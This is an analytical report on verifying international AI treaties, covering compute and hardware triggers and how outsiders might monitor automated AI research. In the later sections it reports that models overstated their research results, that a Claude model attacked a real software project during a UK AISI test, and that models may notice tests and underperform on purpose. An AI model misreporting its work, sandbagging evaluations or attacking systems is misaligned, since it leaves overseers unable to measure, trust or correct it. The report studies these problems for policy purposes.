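Both the cable test and the power test work best when thousands of chips in one building train a model in sync. In distributed training, clusters in different places work on the same model and exchange results less often, so they can use slower connections. Each site also draws less power and is harder to find.

But using many sites creates other risks for a cheat. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. MIRI argues that a single discovery might expose the rest, because inspectors could find evidence of the connections between them. That seems right for a large operation in a country that accepts inspections, but it is less clear if the government refuses them.

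Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computation. If it took nine tenths, inspectors who counted only the adjustments would record a run of 10²⁴ FLOP as 10²³.

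A treaty could also count the attempts, but inspectors would then have to know how a model's answers were used. The same answer to a mathematics problem might go to a student or into the next round of training. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, none of which was reinforcement learning, and Kimpson and colleagues modelled only training with a regular cycle. Power measurements may also work on reinforcement learning, but these tests do not show that they do.

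Inspectors would therefore probably have to check what a company says it is running. Baker and colleagues propose comparing each declared job with measurements of the chips. If the job seems unnecessarily slow, or the chips use more power than it requires, the chips may also be doing something else. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared job on trusted chips and compare the results. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar mixture of inspectors, cameras, sensors and cryptographic proof of what a company trained.

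*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that checking the total amount of training, or the split between training and inference, would be enough on its own. One reason to agree is that inference can include AI research by existing models, which power measurements would not distinguish from chatbot use.

The monitoring equipment isn't ready yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that building monitoring features into chips and making them secure against a government would take two to five years, though weaker versions might take only months. Cost seems a smaller obstacle. In their summary of a podcast about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, which would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Until the equipment works, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be off. Koopmanschap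 and Barten consider switching the chips off a reliable last resort, because once the chips are gathered in monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

### How algorithmic progress weakens a fixed limit

Under the MIRI draft, reporting begins at 10²² FLOP and the ban begins at 10²⁴. If algorithms improve threefold a year, after 4.2 years a developer can do with 10²² FLOP what took 10²⁴ at the start. Someone with 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could then do in a week what used to take two years.

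Scher and Thiergart also cite a 1.6-fold yearly gain in chips' performance per watt. Combined with better algorithms, this cuts the electricity needed for a given result by a factor of 4.8 each year. The next table starts with a run that takes 28 hours on 10,000 H100s and shows what it would later take to train an equally capable model in the same time.

| Years later | FLOP needed | H100-equivalents | Power for the chips |
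|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 7 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1,100 | 300 kW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 120 | 13 kW |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 14 | 0.6 kW |

A site that inspectors can probably find would shrink enough within four years to be nearly impossible to find from outside, and enough within six years to be legal without any monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of computation below which a method of enforcement stops working. They expect the search for hidden sites to reach this point first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should keep working longer, although the cost rises as more people own enough chips to matter.

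The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, so it mostly reflects progress made before AI did much of the research. If the real rate were twofold, the hundredfold drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take 6.6 years, and if it were tenfold, two years. If AI doubled the pace of research, two years of progress would fit into one, so the annual gain would rise from threefold to ninefold and the drop would take 2.1 years. Lowering a treaty's limits once a year could be enough at the slowest of these rates, but at the fastest, inspectors would each year have to find clusters a tenth the size of those they looked for the year before.

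The calculation assumes that research continues freely. If the MIRI draft's restrictions on research worked, its limits would weaken much more slowly, but those restrictions are considerably harder to enforce than limits on hardware.

### Hardened and underground sites

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat heavy protection of an AI project as a possible provocation. The form of that protection determines whether anyone could detect it in time.

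Physical protection of a large new site would probably be visible during construction. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the largest sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. Building one underground would presumably take longer and require a lot of digging. The site would still need a major power connection and some way to release its heat. Transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues note that a builder could bury them, but this too would be slow and visible to satellites. They doubt that any large data centres now have buried lines.

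Those images would show that somebody was building a large, well-protected site that needed a lot of power. They might not show that it was for AI, since governments also put military headquarters and weapons factories underground. If the site were much smaller than 10 MW, its power connection and cooling would also reveal little.

Other kinds of protection do not show up in photographs. A company can vet its staff, encrypt its models or disconnect a site from the internet without altering the building. A rival would learn of these measures from spies, if at all.

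### The five tests applied to hardware

The five tests for a workable trigger give quite different results for the four kinds of hardware trigger:

| | Training compute | Cluster size | Chip production | Hardened sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider see it? | Only with inspectors or meters at the site | Mostly, above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Yes, while few factories can make the chips | Large construction work, but not digital security |
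| Does it show early enough? | Not on large clusters, which finish in hours | Yes, often a year or more ahead | Yes, before anyone can use the chips | Yes, for new buildings |
| Can an observer tell it from permitted work? | Usually, but perhaps not for reinforcement learning | No | No | No |
| Does it hold up as methods improve? | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Would rivals read it alike? | If they agree on what counts as training | Roughly | Mostly | Probably not |

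Training compute is closest to what the treaties are meant to limit, but outsiders could not measure it without access to the site. It would work as a trigger in a treaty that already had inspectors, but it would be nearly useless as a trigger for sabotage between rivals that allow no inspections.

Rivals could disagree about the size of a cluster even with the same photographs, because cooling equipment indicates how much power a site uses but not which chips it contains. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents drawing 237 MW, and projects 904,000 drawing 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The power for each H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. An analyst could therefore estimate that an unknown 100 MW site has 84,000 or 229,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how old they assume the chips are. Inspectors could settle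 the question by looking at the chips.

Chip production does best on the first two tests, and it is close to what Abecassis would prefer to limit, partly because it gives much more notice than automated research. But almost any use of AI needs more chips, so a rise in production would be poor grounds for an attack. Chip production is better suited to a negotiated cap, with inspectors at the factories. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a cap below the rate of replacement would gradually reduce the number in use, including those that nobody had found. Better algorithms would work against this. If the stock of chips halved every two years while algorithms improved threefold a year, then after two years the remaining chips could do about 4.5 times as much as the full stock could at the start.

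## Interviews, tests and company disclosures: could automated AI research be monitored

Two data centres can look identical and draw the same power while one runs a chatbot and the other runs AI systems that design their successors. Fully automated AI research, the trigger that Hendrycks and his co-authors have defended most, depends on that difference, as do the MIRI draft's research ban and any judgement about a rival's intentions. To check any of these, outsiders have to rely on what researchers tell them, how models perform in tests and what companies disclose.

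### What AI researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviews included questions about red lines.

The sample is not representative. The team invited 182 people, many of whom it found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through earlier participants. Those who agreed probably take the idea more seriously than most. One author alone sorted the answers into themes, and Anthropic's AI model Claude classified each person's position on questions such as red lines. The study is therefore better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many researchers accept them.

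Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over whether red lines would help. A forecaster at a nonprofit gave the most basic objection: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. People fear a runaway process of self-improvement, which nobody knows how to measure. A score on a programming test is easy to measure, but a harmless model might reach the chosen score, and a project might be dangerous without reaching it.

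One participant, a company researcher, suggested as a milestone AI that can complete tasks that take people 40 hours, and guessed that this was about five doublings away. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since measured progress towards it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. They use a "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate they will pass 40 hours in about two months. A government that had adopted this milestone as a red line in 2025 would soon have to act on it, although models still do badly at inventing new research methods.

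Participants also worried about timing and enforcement. A former company researcher said that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Another participant expected verification to be "a nightmare". Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, for example through mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Such reports would give a government much better evidence, but would not specify when it should act.

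That evidence may be getting harder to obtain from public products. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The usual reasons given for keeping them were that a release would help competitors and that companies need the computing power. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries.

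A consensus statement by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposes a red line of this kind, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A company could comply by having a manager approve each step, which might not slow its research.

### What outsiders could tell in late 2026

The closest look inside a company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

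These figures are rough. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

An outsider would have found it difficult to establish even this much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. He adds that even METR's staff had not expected the acceleration to be substantial.

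Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

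Both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI might contribute a great deal while only keeping progress at its usual pace. The company and Kavukcuoglu might also have meant different things by a speed-up, or the situation might have changed in a few weeks. A foreign government could not tell from these statements whether Google DeepMind had crossed a line.

Tests of whether AI can do research alone suggest more modest abilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, which has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models'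 write-ups also overstated their results, so an inspector could not rely on an AI's own account of its progress.

This is one test of one method, and it doesn't contradict METR's estimate. AI that is poor at choosing research ideas could still make a company much faster if people choose the ideas and AI writes the code and runs the experiments. In fifteen of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants drew a similar distinction between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

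### Why "fully automated" is a late line

Hendrycks and Khoja would consider sabotage clearly justified if a huge number of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has reached that point, but if METR is right, Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as it did before. A company could far more than double its pace before its research counted as fully automated.

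The 88% figure is also a poor measure of how fast the work is going. Suppose a code change used to take an engineer an hour, but with AI, 88% of changes take ten minutes of an engineer's time and the rest take none. The average would fall from 60 minutes to 8.8, so each engineer could handle almost seven times as many changes, even though people would still be involved in 88% of them.

There might also be little time between partial and full automation. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolations like this could easily be wrong, but if this one is roughly right, monitoring equipment that takes one or two years to prepare might not be ready in time.

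Full automation might also be less dangerous than the plans assume. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of when AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. The second depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible, and how much further improvement that research produces. If each improvement were 0.8 times as large as the last, the improvements would shrink toward zero and the total gain would be five times the first improvement. If each were 1.2 times as large as the last, the improvements would keep growing.

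After METR's assessment, Davidson thought early automation was much more likely, but an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning, so readers cannot check it.

A trigger based on acceleration itself would avoid some of these problems. METR's work suggests that acceleration can be measured, but only roughly, when a company cooperates.

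### Ways to measure automation

Companies and researchers already publish several measures, which can give very different impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even if the figure were accurate, the overall speed-up could be much smaller. If writing code had been half of the work and became eight times as fast while nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

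| Measure | Late 2026 figure | Main weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of public models | 27 hours on the new tasks | Leaves out unreleased models and work that is hard to score |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level, as of mid-2026 | Counts quantity only |
| Code changes that need a person at Google DeepMind | About 88% | Ignores how long the person spends |
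| Pace of model improvement at Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace | Needs internal data, and AI is only one possible cause |
| Gain from an AI-invented training method | At most 15% of the human method's | Covers one method, and later models may already know it |

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a way to track the automation of AI research, modelled on O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in different occupations. Knowing which tasks AI had taken over would be more useful than a single percentage for how much of the work was automated. For example, an inspector could see that AI had started choosing experiments as well as running them, which is probably the change that matters most.

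Companies would have to supply most of the information, and they would have more reason to distort it if their answers could lead to a ban or an attack. A company that wanted to keep its research "human-led" could require an engineer to approve every code change without reading it. The share of changes involving people would rise to 100%, and the research would barely slow down. The US bill to monitor self-improving AI sets no limit, so companies might report more honestly under it than they would to a treaty inspector.

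### What capability tests can miss

Testing a model is easier than auditing a company, but tests work best when a computer can mark the answers. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgement matters a lot in research, so a test made up only of programming tasks would probably exaggerate how close AI is to doing research alone.

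The time horizon is also the length of task that a model completes only half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon would have about a one in a thousand chance of completing ten 27-hour tasks in a row, if the outcomes were independent. A long research project contains many such tasks. But developers can check the results and run the model again, so it could contribute much more than it could if every task had to succeed on the first try.

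To test models on something closer to real work, Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models scored 65% on average in October. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), but no model met the standard for Epoch AI's employees on any task. A trigger set at an average score of 80% would therefore already have been met, but not one set at the employee standard.

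Tests also go out of date quickly. Two newer models did better at Epoch AI's research challenge, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so the result is weaker evidence of their ability to invent one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a treaty body takes that long to test a model and agree on the result, the leading models may by then have time horizons twice as long.

Some models recognise that they are being tested. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. They might have attacked less because they were better behaved or only because they noticed the test. A model that recognised a test of its research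 ability could do badly on purpose, and a developer hoping to avoid a ban might train it to do so.

Tests can show that a model has an ability, but failing a test is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Test results are therefore better grounds for imposing a restriction than for lifting one. A company could also submit its public model for testing and keep a stronger one for its own research.

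### When a company and its reviewer disagree

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

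METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, after reading the later assessment, that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold too. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

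The company and its reviewers were cooperating and shared much of the same private data, yet they could not settle whether the company had crossed a threshold. Rival governments would have less information and much more to lose. As with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, a precise threshold does not help much when the estimates are uncertain and fall close to it.

Publishing the data that would best show how a company automates its research might also teach a rival to automate its own. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the redactions, but the concern is reasonable.

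Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, so an inspection that uncovered a powerful new training method would reveal it to both governments. Inspectors could instead report only whether a country had complied, but each government would then have to trust inspectors whose evidence it could not see.

A company's own government can get information from it more easily than a foreign government can. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full assessment. China could not subpoena Anthropic, and it might not believe what Congress told it.

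### Checking a research ban

Banned research needs few visible facilities, so a short-notice inspection would often find little. The MIRI draft provides for 24 hours' notice, which is too short to dismantle a large data centre unnoticed but long enough to delete code or send a researcher home. Auditors who worked in an organisation every day would be more likely to find banned research, provided they understood the work well enough to recognise a banned idea.

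Interviews with staff could help, as METR's did at Anthropic. But Scher and colleagues would allow a researcher's own government to supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. A researcher on a secret state project would be unlikely to confess with an official present. The draft's whistleblower rules are more promising. They would void confidentiality agreements that prevented someone from reporting a violation, and would protect relatives as well as the whistleblower. Some researchers might report a project because they were afraid of what it was building.

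Large secret projects have many potential whistleblowers. If each of 200 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. With a team of five, the chance would be 5%. A government could lower the chance of a leak by choosing people it trusted, but it would need many of them to run a large project.

Automation weakens this check. If AI allowed 20 people to do the work of 200, the chance of a report would fall from 87% to 18%. Rivals would most need human sources once a project was nearly automated, but the project would then have fewer employees for inspectors to interview or spies to recruit.

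Governments could also make legitimate work more attractive. The drafters cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar programme for AI researchers would probably be cheap compared with what companies spend on AI, and would make a specialist's disappearance easier to notice. It would help less with someone who pursued a forbidden idea in their spare time.

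Espionage can reach places inspectors cannot. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied on intelligence from member states when it investigated undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. But copied files are easier to deny than photographs of buildings, and governments are often reluctant to reveal their sources, so evidence that convinces one government may not convince others.

Spies might be the only way to learn some of a rival's intentions, but others are public. Owen and Bye note that leading AI companies openly say they are building automated researchers, so a trigger based on the intention to automate AI research would already have been met. A state would want to know whether its rival's government meant to use the result for dominance, but that government might not yet have decided.

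### When running existing models is enough

MIRI's draft mainly limits training, on the premise that running the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence. MIRI recognised that if models could do much of the research, governments would have to control inference as well.

The premise now looks doubtful. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, running existing models has made that progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. Under the draft, a company could keep running those models. Using them for banned research would be illegal, but a power meter that distinguishes training from inference would not detect it.

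The limits on training would still slow such research, because both people and AI need to test their ideas by training models. Any run above 10²² FLOP would require approval and could use only approved techniques. But 16 H100s, which nobody would monitor, could run a hundred experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP in about a week. Davidson suggests that some better algorithms may emerge only at larger scales. If so, small experiments would miss them, and the draft's limits would work better.

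The effect on the treaty could still be large. The drafters cite a threefold yearly gain from algorithmic progress. At that rate, a developer would need 4.2 years to do with 10²² FLOP what took 10²⁴ at the start. If the research ban cut progress to a quarter of its usual speed, this would take 16.8 years. If AI then doubled the output of the researchers who broke the ban, it would take 8.4 years. These figures are rough, since nobody knows how well a ban would work, but they show how existing models could remove much of the delay a treaty was meant to create.

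Governments could try to monitor what models are asked to do. Companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, and they could look for AI research in the same way, although a research task broken into small pieces could look much like ordinary programming. Scher and colleagues do not know how hard or reliable such monitoring would be. It would be far more intrusive than checking for training, because inspectors might need access to private conversations and confidential code.

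It might be more practical for a treaty to require companies to put their most capable models in monitored facilities or delete them. Participants in the interview study worried that companies would keep such models secret, but an unreleased model is also easier to control because it exists in far fewer places. The requirement would not work for models that anyone can download, and this gap would become harder to close each time a developer released one that was good at AI research. Miotti's draft does formally cover downloadable models, because it bans running models above its ceiling as well as training them.

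### The five tests applied to research, capability and intent

| | Automated research | Measured capability | Banned research | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider see it? | Only with a company's internal data | For released models | Large projects perhaps, small ones probably not | Public ambitions, but not secret plans |
| Does it show early enough to act? | Partial automation probably does; full automation may not | Yes, if testers get unreleased models | Only if somebody reports it in time | Often, but it may change |
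| Can an observer tell it apart from permitted work? | Not easily, because AI already helps with most code | Tests show what a model can do, not how people use it | Often not | Rarely |
| Does it hold up as methods improve? | Mostly | Only if testers keep replacing the tests | Only if officials keep updating the list | Yes |
| Would rivals read it alike? | Probably not | Perhaps, if they ran the same tests together | Probably not | No |

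A trigger based on automated research has a clear advantage over a limit on computation because better algorithms do not weaken it. AI systems that design their successors without people meet the definition however few chips they need. But a foreign government would find such research much harder to detect than a large data centre.

A trigger based on measured capability would work best if testers had regular access to a company's internal models. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could have this access because their own government could require it. Rival governments could agree to test each other's models jointly, although each might worry about giving away its best system or the tests it used to look for weaknesses.

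Different expectations about AI would also make agreement harder. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible and that Chinese companies were more interested in applications. This is one person's account and may not represent opinion in China, especially within its government. But if Chinese officials do hold this view, they might see automated research as an ordinary productivity gain while American officials see it as grounds for sabotage.
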